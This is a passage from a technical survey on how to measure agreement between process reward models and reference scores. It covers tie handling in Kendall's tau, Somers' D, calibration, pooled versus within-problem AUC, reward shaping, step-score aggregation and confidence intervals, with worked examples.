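The reward model has the lower rho but finds the best program more often. Its rho is lower mostly because it orders the bad programs less accurately, which hardly matters to someone who only wants the best one. On MBPP-R+, a second benchmark built in the same way, the gap at the bottom of the ranking was even wider, at 39.2 against 68.7 per cent, and the reward model again did better at the top.

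### References with only two values

Many references, such as step validity or final-answer correctness, are binary. All correct outputs then tie with each other in the reference, and so do all incorrect ones. This lowers the highest value tau-b can reach.

Suppose there are *a* correct and *b* incorrect outputs, with *n* = *a* + *b*, and the PRM gives no two outputs the same score. Only the *ab* pairs with one correct and one incorrect output can be concordant or discordant, so C + D = *ab*. The AUC is the share of these pairs that are concordant, C/*ab*. It follows that

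C − D = *ab*(2 AUC − 1)

Since the PRM's scores have no ties, the first bracket in the formula for tau-b is *ab*. The second is the number of all pairs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Dividing gives

τ-b = *ab*(2 AUC − 1) / √( *ab* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ) = (2 AUC − 1) × √( 2*ab* / (*n*(*n* − 1)) )

With four correct outputs out of eight, the square root is √(32/56), or 0.756, so a perfect PRM, with an AUC of 1, gets only 0.756. An observed value of 0.6 corresponds to an AUC of 0.90, though it may look mediocre.

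The same ties lower the maximum possible tau-a and rho. *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023), a paper on word order, proves that tau-a cannot exceed 1 minus the share of tied pairs. Substituting average ranks into Pearson's formula gives a maximum rho of √(3*ab*/(*n*² − 1)). The table lists the values for a perfect PRM with no tied scores.

| Correct outputs out of 8 | tau-a | tau-b | rho | AUC |
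|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 1 |

The ceiling on tau-b depends on how many outputs are correct, so a PRM can appear to get worse because the problems become harder or easier. In a large sample where one step in ten is wrong, tau-b cannot exceed about 0.42. Two PRMs can still be compared on the same outputs if neither has tied scores, because they then have the same ceiling.

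*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) formulates tau-b in a way that explains the ceiling. Each scorer has a list with one entry per pair of outputs: +1 if the first output scores higher, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they tie. Tau-b is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 only if the lists are identical, so the PRM would also have to tie all the correct outputs with each other and all the incorrect outputs with each other.

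Walz and colleagues show that no symmetric coefficient, one that stays the same when the two scorers swap places, can avoid this problem. A PRM without ties can predict every binary label perfectly, but the labels cannot predict how the PRM orders the correct outputs among themselves. The solution is to treat the reference as the thing to predict, and to divide only by the number of pairs that differ in it:

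Somers' D = (C − D) / (C + D + T_P)

For a binary reference, Somers' D equals 2 AUC − 1, so a perfect PRM gets 1. The selection error is (1 − Somers' D)/2, even if the PRM's scores contain ties, and in the binary case this equals 1 − AUC.

References with a few levels, such as the planning data's five scores or the nine possible estimates from eight completions, also have a ceiling below 1. If there are *k* equally common levels and the PRM has no ties, a perfect PRM reaches 1 − 1/*k* on tau-a and √(1 − 1/*k*) on tau-b in a large sample. For three levels, that is 0.67 and 0.82. Walz and colleagues propose a version of rho for such cases, the asymmetric grade correlation. If Q and R are the average ranks from the PRM and the reference, and *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 is the mean rank, it is

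AGC = Σ(Q − *m*)(R − *m*) / Σ(R − *m*)²

It also reaches 1 for a perfect PRM and equals 2 AUC − 1 for a binary reference. In their calculations with normally distributed scores, it changed much less with the number of levels than Somers' D did, so it is a good choice when the number of levels is arbitrary.

### Ties in the PRM's scores

A PRM outputs a continuous score, but exact ties still occur when scores saturate near 0 or 1. For example, σ maps raw scores of 18 and 20 to numbers so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic stores both as exactly 1. Rounding scores to two decimals creates many more ties. Because σ is strictly increasing, researchers who have the raw scores can recover the lost order by ranking those instead.

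Suppose a third PRM, Z, gives solutions A, B and C a score of 1 and D, E and F a score of 0. It puts nine pairs in the right order and none in the wrong order, but ties the remaining six. The common conventions for handling ties give very different results.

| Treatment of the PRM's six tied pairs | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | (C − D)/(C + D) | 1.00 |
| Tau-b | (C − D)/√((C + D + T_P)(C + D + T_R)) | 0.77 |
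| Count them as neither right nor wrong (tau-a) | (C − D)/(all pairs) | 0.60 |
| Count them as errors | (C − D − T_P)/(all pairs) | 0.20 |

Dropping the ties makes Z look perfect, although it gives A, B and C the same score. Tau-a and Somers' D agree here because the reference has no ties, and both give Z a selection error of 0.2, the same as X and Y. Counting ties this way matches the actual choice between two outputs if selection breaks ties at random.

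The convention for handling ties can change which scorer ranks higher. Deutsch and colleagues report that the Workshop on Machine Translation, which compares automatic scorers of translations, used four conventions between 2010 and 2022. On English–German translations, a scorer based on GPT-4 gave equal scores to about 70 per cent of pairs. It ranked first out of 18 scorers under tau-b, but fifteenth when its ties counted as errors.

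Another weakness of tau-b is that it is undefined (0/0) when a PRM gives every answer to a problem the same score. Rho and Pearson's r are undefined in this case too. Software typically drops such cases from the average, so a scorer can benefit from ties on the hardest problems. Deutsch and colleagues found that rounding one scorer's output into a few levels greatly raised its average tau-b but left fewer cases in the average. In the workshop's own data, a scorer with many ties averaged 0.281 on 773 source sentences, ahead of a rival that averaged 0.270 on 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, the rival averaged 0.296. Selection error avoids this problem because a constant PRM gets 0.5. However, if all the answers to a problem have the same true score, there is no order to recover, and leaving the problem out is reasonable.

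Researchers may also want to credit a scorer for recognising when two outputs are equally good. Deutsch and colleagues propose pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the scorer orders or ties correctly. In their example, six outputs have true scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer swaps the top two outputs but ties the other four, so it gets 14 of the 15 pairs right. Another orders the top two correctly but gives all six outputs different scores, so it misses the six ties and gets nine pairs right. Tau-b is almost the same for both scorers, 0.78 and 0.77, while pairwise accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

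For best-of-N selection, there is no reason to prefer the first scorer, because it would return the second-best output, and ordering equally good outputs does no harm. Pairwise accuracy is more useful when the goal is to know whether two outputs differ at all. Deutsch and colleagues apply it to scorers that rarely produce exact ties by treating differences below a threshold as ties. They choose the threshold that gives the best result on the test data. The threshold did not transfer well between two years of Chinese–English translations, probably because the share of true ties rose from 23 to 41 per cent.

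### Measures that give more weight to the top

The simplest measure for best-of-N is top-1 accuracy, the share of problems on which the PRM's highest-scoring output is truly the best. When several outputs share the highest score, Ficek and colleagues give fractional credit, so Z would get one third for tying A with B and C. Top-1 accuracy treats all wrong choices alike, whether the chosen output is nearly as good as the best or worthless.

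Regret also measures the size of the mistake. It is the exact score of the best available output minus that of the chosen one. In the example, it is 0.6 for X and 0 for Y. If the reference is binary, regret is 1 when the PRM selects a wrong answer even though a correct one was available, and 0 otherwise. Both measures depend on the number of outputs to choose from, so researchers need to report that number.

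Weighted rank correlations still use the whole ranking but count errors near the top more heavily. One is average precision (AP) correlation, which both Vigna and the overview in *Weighting by Tying* (2023) describe. For each output below the first in the PRM's ranking, we find the share of the outputs above it that truly belong above it. The coefficient is twice the average of these shares, minus 1. For X the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1, which gives 0.27. For Y they are 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which gives 0.69.

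AP correlation assumes that there are no ties. Vigna proposes a weighted tau that allows them. Each pair of outputs *i* and *j*, with ranks *k*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ counted from 1 at the top, receives the weight

*w*ᵢⱼ = 1/*k*ᵢ + 1/*k*ⱼ

Without ties, the weighted tau is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs. We compute it once with weights from the true ranks and once with weights from the PRM's ranks, then average the two values. These values are 0.58 and 0.33 for X, and 0.79 and 0.74 for Y.

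| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tau | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rho | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Weighted tau | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AP correlation | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Regret | 0.6 | 0 |

The choice of weights can largely determine the result. Vigna ranked about four million Wikipedia articles by their number of incoming links and by PageRank, a score that also depends on how important the linking pages are. The two top-20 lists were very similar, but the ordinary tau was only 0.75 because the order of the millions of obscure articles was noisy. The weighted tau was 0.95, but it dropped to 0.76 with weights that fell more slowly down the ranking and rose to 1.00 with weights that fell faster.

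*Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) notes that if we multiply the two outputs' weights instead of adding them, the coefficient barely changes when the first and last outputs of a long ranking are swapped. This happens because the last output's weight is close to 0. This insensitivity is a serious flaw for judging PRMs, since putting the worst answer first is the most damaging mistake in best-of-N.

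A weighted coefficient is most useful when the PRM has to find several good outputs, or when the number of candidates is not yet known. A beam search that keeps three of the six solutions would keep D, A and B with X, and A, B and F with Y. Both sets contain the best solution, but X's set is better on average, at 0.73 against 0.60. All the top-weighted measures in the table rank Y above X, so they would be misleading if the average quality of the beam mattered. When it is known how the PRM will be used, it is better to measure the outcome of that use directly.

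Some researchers report both a top-1 measure and a rank correlation. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, asked language models to judge lists of two to five programs, only one of which passed every test. They used top-1 accuracy as a proxy for how well a model would do in best-of-N and tau-b as a proxy for how useful it would be as a reward in training, and they describe both proxies as imperfect. They chose tau-b over tau-a because scoring each program by the number of comparisons it won often produced ties.

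### Measures of level

The Brier score measures the squared distance between a PRM's scores *r* and the outcomes *y*, which are 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ(*r* − *y*)²

If a prefix has a true value of *p*, the expected contribution of a score *r* is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *r* = *p*, so a PRM does best by giving the true probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Park and colleagues note that the Brier score usually stays above 0 even with perfect calibration. This happens because the second term does not depend on the PRM.

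Expected calibration error (ECE) groups outputs with similar scores into bins and compares each bin's mean score with its share of successes:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*n*) × |mean score in bin *b* − share of successes in bin *b*|

Here *n*_b is the number of outputs in the bin. Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to ten prefixes, six of which lead to a correct answer, and 0.3 to another ten, two of which do. Its ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.20. The table compares this PRM with a recalibrated version, which replaces 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.2, and with a PRM that gives every prefix 0.4, the overall success rate.

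| PRM | AUC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores (0.9 and 0.3) | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Recalibrated scores (0.6 and 0.2) | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Constant score (0.4) | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 |

Recalibration improves both measures of level, the ECE and the Brier score, without changing the AUC. The constant PRM also beats the original on both, and Park and colleagues warn that ECE can give such a PRM an unfairly good score. The Brier score at least separates the constant PRM from the recalibrated one.

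For graded references, such as the share of tests passed, the mean absolute difference between the two scores serves a similar purpose. Ficek and colleagues report this difference, but they first rescaled each reward model's scores using the highest and lowest scores for each problem, so for those models it doesn't reflect the level of the original scores.

None of these measures shows whether a PRM's scores are too high or too low. The mean signed error, the average of *r* − *p*, does. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error for a single prefix into two parts:

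*r* − *p*₂ = (*r* − *p*₁) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Here *p*₁ is the prefix value for the model that produced the training labels, and *p*₂ is the value for the model that now continues the text. The first part is the PRM's error, and the second comes from the change of model. When a weaker model continued the prefixes, the PRM's scores were too high on average. If the weaker model's values are lower but in the same order, the rank correlation stays the same. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise found that recalibrating one PRM for six models helped most with the weakest ones.

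The level matters when a score determines how much computation to spend. If each continuation of a prefix succeeds with probability *p*, Park and colleagues show that the number of continuations needed to get at least one right answer with probability *c* is

N = log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*)

rounded up. For a 95 per cent chance, a prefix with a value of 0.2 needs 14 continuations. If the PRM scores it at 0.6, the formula gives only four, and the actual chance of getting a right answer is 59 per cent.

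## Which outputs should be ranked together?

A PRM's rank correlation with the verifier depends on which outputs we rank together. Suppose a PRM scores three answers to an easy problem and three to a hard one.

| Problem | Exact score | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.30 |

The PRM ranks the answers to each problem in exactly the reverse order, so tau is −1 for both problems. If we rank all six answers together, Σ*d*² is 16 and rho is 1 − 96/210, or about 0.54. Pearson's r is higher, at 0.92. The pooled coefficients are positive because the PRM correctly scores every answer to the easy problem above every answer to the hard one. Best-of-3 selection would still return the worst answer to each problem.

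### Agreement within problems and across them

If there are no ties, pooled tau is a weighted average of two parts:

τ pooled = λ × τ within + (1 − λ) × τ between

Here λ is the share of pairs whose two answers belong to the same problem. In the example it is 6/15, so pooled tau is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. In a real benchmark λ is much smaller. With 500 problems and eight answers to each, every answer can be paired with 3,999 others, but only 7 of those belong to the same problem, so λ is about 0.18 per cent. The pooled coefficient then hardly depends on the order within problems.

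Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the same formula for the AUC, with λ counted over pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. A scorer given only the problem assigns the same score to every answer to that problem, so its within-problem AUC is exactly 0.5. Its pooled AUC can still be high, as when an estimate of each problem's difficulty, made without reading the answer, reached 0.873 on 192,000 answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Bulut also rebuilt a published probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations on the first few tokens to predict whether the answer will be right. Its AUC was 0.849 when pooled and 0.496 within problems.

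The gap between pooled and within-question results varies in size. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tests measures of a model's certainty as predictors of correctness. When answers to different questions were pooled, about 99 per cent of correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions. One measure had an AUC of 0.799 when pooled and 0.583 within questions. The latter is above the chance level of 0.5, so the measure had some ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

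*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (Zhan, Liu and Gao, 2026) proves that a scorer can have a pooled AUC close to 1 and still select answers at random. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and each answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right on an easy problem and a 5 per cent chance on a hard one. A scorer that gives 1 to every answer to an easy problem and 0 to every answer to a hard one has a pooled AUC of 0.95. But it gives all answers to the same problem the same score, so best-of-N picks among them at random.

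They saw something similar with a real PRM for a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in the words in any order. The PRM's pooled AUC on finished answers was 0.78. When it chose among eight answers, 42.8 per cent of its choices were right, compared with 43.1 per cent for a single sample. When it chose among 32, it beat a random choice by 22 percentage points, so it had some ability to rank answers to the same problem. But the pooled AUC didn't show how well it would select answers.

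Best-of-N compares only answers to the same problem, so it depends on within-problem agreement. Group-relative training does too, because subtracting the group's mean score removes any information in the PRM scores about which problem is easier. In the opening example, the easy problem's mean PRM score is 0.85, so the best answer gets a reward of −0.05 and the worst gets +0.05. The same happens with the hard problem. Training would push the policy toward worse answers on both, despite the pooled rho of 0.54.

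Pooled agreement is useful for decisions that compare scores across problems. A developer might show users only the answers that score above a fixed threshold, send the lowest-scoring ones to a human, or spend more samples on problems where every score is low. For these uses, it helps to know that a problem is hard. As *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) points out, the gap between the pooled and within-problem AUC comes from ranking problems against each other, so it makes sense to report both.

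Researchers who evaluate automatic scores for translations face the same choice. Deutsch and colleagues report that the Workshop on Machine Translation traditionally computed a correlation for each source sentence and averaged the results, pooled all translations in 2021, and in 2022 used both methods along with a third that groups by translation system. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes a useful control in the workshop's 2024 data, a "sentinel" scorer that receives only the source sentence and so gives every translation of that sentence the same score. A good evaluation method should rank this scorer near the bottom. A PRM study could include a similar control that receives only the problem.

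### Agreement problem by problem

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) computes a separate AUC for each problem, comparing learned scores with an exact check on 512 sampled answers. For contest mathematics problems, the learned score is the last step score from the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the check is a comparison with the published answer. For programming problems, the score comes from CodeScaler, which scores finished programs, and the check is running each program on hidden tests.

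| | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 83 | 27 |
| Mean AUC | 0.865 | 0.597 |
| Median AUC | 0.915 | 0.609 |
| Middle half of problems | 0.779–0.980 | 0.443–0.785 |
| Problems above 0.5 | 96% | 70% |

On about three in ten mathematics problems, the PRM ranked answers no better than chance or even backwards, which an average across problems does not show. Dughmi and colleagues also propose a search method that decides how many answers to generate and check. Their guarantee on how much work this takes assumes that, for every problem, a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. An AUC truly below 0.5 would violate that assumption, but some of the low values may be noise. If only one of the 512 answers is right, the problem's AUC depends entirely on where that answer happens to rank.

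The table gives each problem equal weight. We could instead weight each problem by its number of correct–incorrect pairs, as a pooled AUC does. With eight answers per problem, a problem has 16 such pairs if four answers are correct but only seven if one is, so this weighting emphasises problems of medium difficulty. Equal weights are better if each problem matters equally to the user.

### Ranking steps instead of solutions

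Steps from the same solution are not independent, because a PRM that misreads an early step is likely to misjudge the later ones too. This complicates ranking steps directly, which researchers may want to do because a PRM scores steps.

A step's position can also predict its label. Suppose the reference marks every prefix as wrong once it contains an error. A six-step solution with its first error at step 4 then has the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. A scorer that doesn't read the steps and gives 0.9 to the first, 0.8 to the second and so on has an AUC of 1 on this solution. Labels after the first error are often undefined, but leaving those steps out doesn't help, because the error is then always the last step.

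Researchers can avoid this by comparing steps at the same position, ideally several alternative next steps after the same prefix. Pisano and Navigli's planning data has this form, since their program scores several actions from each state. Beam search makes a similar comparison, between solution prefixes for the same problem that have the same number of steps.

Agreement can also differ between early and late steps. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) correlated a PRM's step scores with whether the final answer was right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They suggest the PRM did not learn how much early steps contribute to the result.

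However, even a perfect PRM would show some decline. A single right-or-wrong outcome is a Monte Carlo estimate from one completion. This limited the correlation to 0.40 in the earlier example, where prefix values had a standard deviation of 0.2. If the standard deviation grows to 0.4 near the end of a solution, the limit rises to 0.8. Zhan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit and found that their PRM's AUC fell from 0.77 on nearly finished answers to 0.54 on almost fully masked ones. Comparing early scores with prefix values estimated from many continuations would show how much of such a decline comes from the PRM's errors.

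If a PRM estimates prefix value, we also have to decide whether to rank its scores or the changes in them. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The fourth step has a low score even though the drop came at the third. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) therefore judges each step by the change in score, much like the progress measure described earlier.

### Different step rewards that favour the same policies

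Two scorers can also give steps different rewards and still favour the same policies. The standard example is potential-based shaping, for which Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number to every prefix. When a step extends prefix *s* to prefix *s*′, shaping adds the following amount to its reward:

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. If γ is 1 and every finished solution has a potential of 0, the amounts added over a complete solution sum to −Φ(*start*), which is the same for every solution to the problem.

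In the example below, solution A is right and solution B is wrong. The potential is 0.5 before the first step. After the first step it is 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, and after the second it is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B.

| Solution | Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Shaped | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | Outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
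| B | Shaped | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

Both rewards give A a total exactly 1 point higher than B's, so after we subtract the group's mean, A gets +0.5 and B gets −0.5 in either case. Yet tau-b between the two rewards over the six steps is only 0.35. A low step-level correlation can therefore be harmless if training uses the total reward. It matters more under other aggregation rules. With the minimum step reward, for example, the solutions tie at 0 under the outcome reward, but A scores −0.1 and B scores −0.4 under the shaped reward.

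Some measures of the distance between two rewards remove shaping first. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) replaces each reward *R* for taking action *a* in state *s* and reaching state *s*′ with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[ γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′) ]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states *S* and *S*′ and actions *A*. For a PRM, a state is a prefix and an action is a step. Any shaping in the first term reappears in the average with the opposite sign, so it cancels apart from a constant. EPIC then computes Pearson's r between the two adjusted rewards and turns it into the distance √((1 − r)/2). The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards differ only by a constant and a positive scaling factor, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

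STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that also remove differences with no effect on the expected reward in the actual environment. Each distance then scales both rewards to a standard size and measures how far apart they are. It provably gives upper and lower bounds on the most a policy could lose by optimising one reward when the other is the true one.

EPIC is awkward to apply to a PRM because its average includes transitions between unrelated prefixes, which no written solution can make. But written reasoning is simpler than most environments because each prefix can be reached in only one way. If γ is 1, two step rewards differ only by shaping if and only if, for each problem, their totals differ by the same constant across all complete solutions. We can therefore ignore shaping by comparing total rewards within each problem. This comparison doesn't measure how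 fast a policy will learn, which shaping can change considerably.

### Combining step scores

To rank solutions, we first need a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one score, and the choice of rule can change the order. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and another has 0.7 for all four steps. The first ranks higher if we take the mean (0.725 against 0.7), but the second ranks higher if we take the minimum (0.7 against 0.2).

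| Rule | First solution | Second solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.70 | Second |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.24 | Second |
| Last | 0.90 | 0.70 | First |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.70 | First |

The minimum and product suit scores that measure validity, while the last score suits those that measure prefix values. The mean ranks the first solution higher only because its three good scores outweigh its bad one.

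The product also favors shorter solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while five steps at 0.91 have a product of 0.62, so the shorter solution ranks higher even though each of its steps scores lower. The geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores, corrects for length. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested this by deleting one step from a solution, scoring it again and checking whether the selected answer changed. With 32 candidates, the selected answer changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean for all seven scorers on both benchmarks, by an average of 9.6 percentage points.

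Changing the rule often changes the selected solution but not the accuracy. With one of these PRMs, Zheng found that the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions on 121 of 500 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, and on 216 of 500 from MATH, a benchmark of harder competition problems. On GSM8K, both rules got 447 right. On MATH, the product got 372 right and the geometric mean 369. In most disagreements, both selected answers were correct, so comparing final answers wouldn't show whether one rule selects solutions with better reasoning.

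Published comparisons use different rules for combining step scores, sometimes within the same table. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* takes the product for PRMs trained as binary classifiers and the minimum for the others, following earlier papers. Li and colleagues rank candidates by the mean for their standard PRM. Some differences between published results may therefore come from the rule.

Cinquin and colleagues compared six rules on the same set of answers, eight for each problem in 23 benchmarks, scored by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used the point-biserial correlation, which is Pearson's r with a binary variable, here whether the answer is right. The table shows the overall correlations they report, the plain averages of their 23 benchmark correlations, and the accuracy of best-of-8 selection.

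| Rule | Reported overall correlation | Plain average over benchmarks | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.575 | 0.52 | 72.2% |
| Last | 0.557 | 0.48 | 72.7% |
| Mean | 0.550 | 0.48 | 72.1% |
| Product | 0.533 | 0.46 | 72.0% |
| Maximum | 0.209 | 0.16 | 68.8% |
| Sum | 0.024 | 0.09 | 67.6% |

The maximum and the sum are clearly worse than the other four rules. The maximum ignores every step but the best, and the sum favors longer outputs. The other four did not differ significantly in accuracy, and the rule with the highest correlation was not the best at selecting outputs.

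Cinquin and colleagues also tested whether searching over steps with a PRM beats best-of-N, which was their main question. None of their search methods did significantly better than best-of-8 with the last score, although some generated far more text. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many branches but uses the PRM only on finished solutions, had the best average rank of the search methods. This fits the finding that the PRM's scores were more informative near the end of a solution.

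The correlations also depended on whether the PRM had been trained on similar problems. On GSM8K and MATH, which were in its training data, the correlation for the minimum was 0.60 and 0.70. On the other 21 benchmarks it averaged 0.51 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.73, so for some unfamiliar problems it was at least as high as for familiar ones.

These correlations cover whole benchmarks, so they mix agreement within and across problems and are a poor guide to how well selection worked. On CARP, where the correlation was 0.15, best-of-8 with the minimum found a correct answer for 62.0 per cent of problems, and a perfect selector would have reached 63.1 per cent. On AMC23, where the correlation was 0.73, it reached 70.0 per cent out of a possible 82.5.

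Zhan and colleagues found that unfamiliar problems had a much larger effect on a scorer trained only on finished answers to GSM8K. On GSM8K, the scorer had an AUC of 0.96, and using it to choose among 32 answers raised accuracy from 43.1 to 82.7 per cent. On MATH, choosing among 32 answers gave an accuracy of 6.1 per cent, slightly below the 6.9 per cent for a single answer, while a perfect selector would have reached 54.1 per cent. The sampling settings also differed between the two benchmarks, so the change of problems may not explain the whole difference.

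### Which policy wrote the outputs

A coefficient describes a PRM's agreement on the outputs of particular policies. If those outputs are all of similar quality, the coefficient will be lower even if the PRM is just as accurate. This is range restriction. Suppose a PRM's score equals the true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. If σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, then

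r = σ / √(σ² + 0.15²)

| Standard deviation of true scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |

The PRM makes errors of the same size in all three rows. Rank correlations fall in a similar way.

A strong policy narrows the range of quality because nearly all its answers are good, and a very weak one does so because nearly all its answers are bad. A low temperature also narrows the range, because the policy chooses its most likely words more often and produces similar answers. Adding some obviously terrible outputs widens the range and can raise the coefficient. Because the coefficient depends on the range, it helps to report the spread of the exact scores next to it. With a binary reference, the AUC doesn't depend on the share of correct answers, but it does depend on how hard the wrong ones are to spot.

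Combining the outputs of several policies widens the range but creates another shortcut. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examined scorers that predict whether a coding agent's attempt to fix a software problem will fail. Predicting failure from the model's identity alone gave a within-problem AUC of 0.72, while the scorers that read the attempt reached 0.60 to 0.61. Adding their scores to the model's identity did not improve the prediction. Similarly, a PRM that only recognised a strong model's style could appear to agree well with the verifier, but it would not help in best-of-N, where all the answers come from one policy.

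Comparing only attempts by the same model at the same problem prevents this but leaves fewer pairs. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) also required both attempts to end with the same visible status, which left only 46 pairs. Its process score ordered 26 pairs correctly and 9 wrongly, and tied 11. Its accuracy was 68.5 per cent with ties counted as half correct, and would be 74.3 per cent with ties excluded.

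The safest sample is therefore a set of answers generated with the policy and temperature that will be used. This is harder to arrange for training, because the policy changes as it learns.

### How precise the coefficient is

To find an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for rho, we first transform it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), with a standard error of about √(1.06/(*n* − 3))

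With 100 independent items and a rho of 0.6, *z* is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.105. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.488 and 0.898, and transforming these back gives an interval for rho from 0.45 to 0.72. So 100 items are too few to distinguish a moderate correlation from a fairly strong one.

The formula doesn't apply to 100 answers from 13 problems, because answers to the same problem are not independent. A common solution is to bootstrap whole problems. We draw as many problems as the dataset contains, with replacement, keep all the outputs of each problem drawn, and compute the coefficient. We repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* uses 2,000 repetitions and tests every scorer on the same draws. Any two scorers are then compared on the same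 mix of easy and hard problems, which usually makes the difference between them more precise than either coefficient alone.

More samples per problem can't make up for too few problems. Dughmi and colleagues scored 13,824 mathematics answers from only 27 problems. Judging by their spread, the per-problem AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the standard error of their mean is about 0.25/√27, or 0.05. The 95 per cent interval around the mean of 0.597 runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.70. The evidence that this PRM ranks answers better than chance on such problems is therefore weaker than the number of answers suggests.

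The bootstrap can overstate significance when only a few problems are informative. In one of Zheng's comparisons, the deletion changed the choice under the product but not under the geometric mean on five problems, and the reverse never happened. The bootstrap interval excluded zero, but an exact test gave a *p*-value of 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Problems whose answers are all right or all wrong have no order to recover, so researchers have to leave them out of a within-problem average. They should report how many there were of each kind. Zhan and colleagues report a median within-problem tau of 0.44 for the 1,182 of their 1,319 problems that had both right and wrong answers. In Dughmi and colleagues' mathematics data, 33 of the 60 original problems dropped out because none of the 512 answers to each was right.

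The number of usable problems also depends on how many answers we sample. If each answer is right with probability *p*, a problem has both kinds among N answers with probability

1 − *p*ᴺ − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

When *p* is 0.95, this is 34 per cent with eight answers and 81 per cent with 32. Two studies of the same policy and benchmark can therefore average over different problems because one sampled more answers per problem. Measuring selection accuracy over all problems avoids this, although problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong contribute the same result whichever PRM we use.

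The omitted problems can still matter in training. If all eight answers in a group are right, an exact verifier provides no training signal, but a PRM will usually give them slightly different scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns even tiny differences into full-sized rewards. The within-problem AUC can't detect this, so the variation in the PRM's scores within such groups is also worth reporting.

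## How closely do existing process reward models agree with their references?

Studies measure agreement between learned scores and references in very different ways. Most of the rank correlations compare scores for whole solutions with the correctness of the final answer, human marks or program test results. Studies of single steps usually measure how often a PRM finds an error. We therefore can't directly compare a tau from one study with an F1 score from another.

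### Finished answers and the final result

In their study of diffusion language models, Zhan and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each GSM8K test problem. For each problem, they computed Kendall's tau between the PRM's scores for the finished answers and whether those answers were right. Tau averaged 0.397 over the 1,182 problems with both right and wrong answers. On 88 per cent of these problems, the right answers had a higher average score than the wrong ones.

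Because the reference is binary, the meaning of 0.397 depends on the version of tau. The table shows what the earlier formulas give for a problem with 16 right answers out of 32.

| Version | Value for a perfect PRM | AUC implied by 0.397 |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Tau-b | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Somers' D | 1 | 0.70 |

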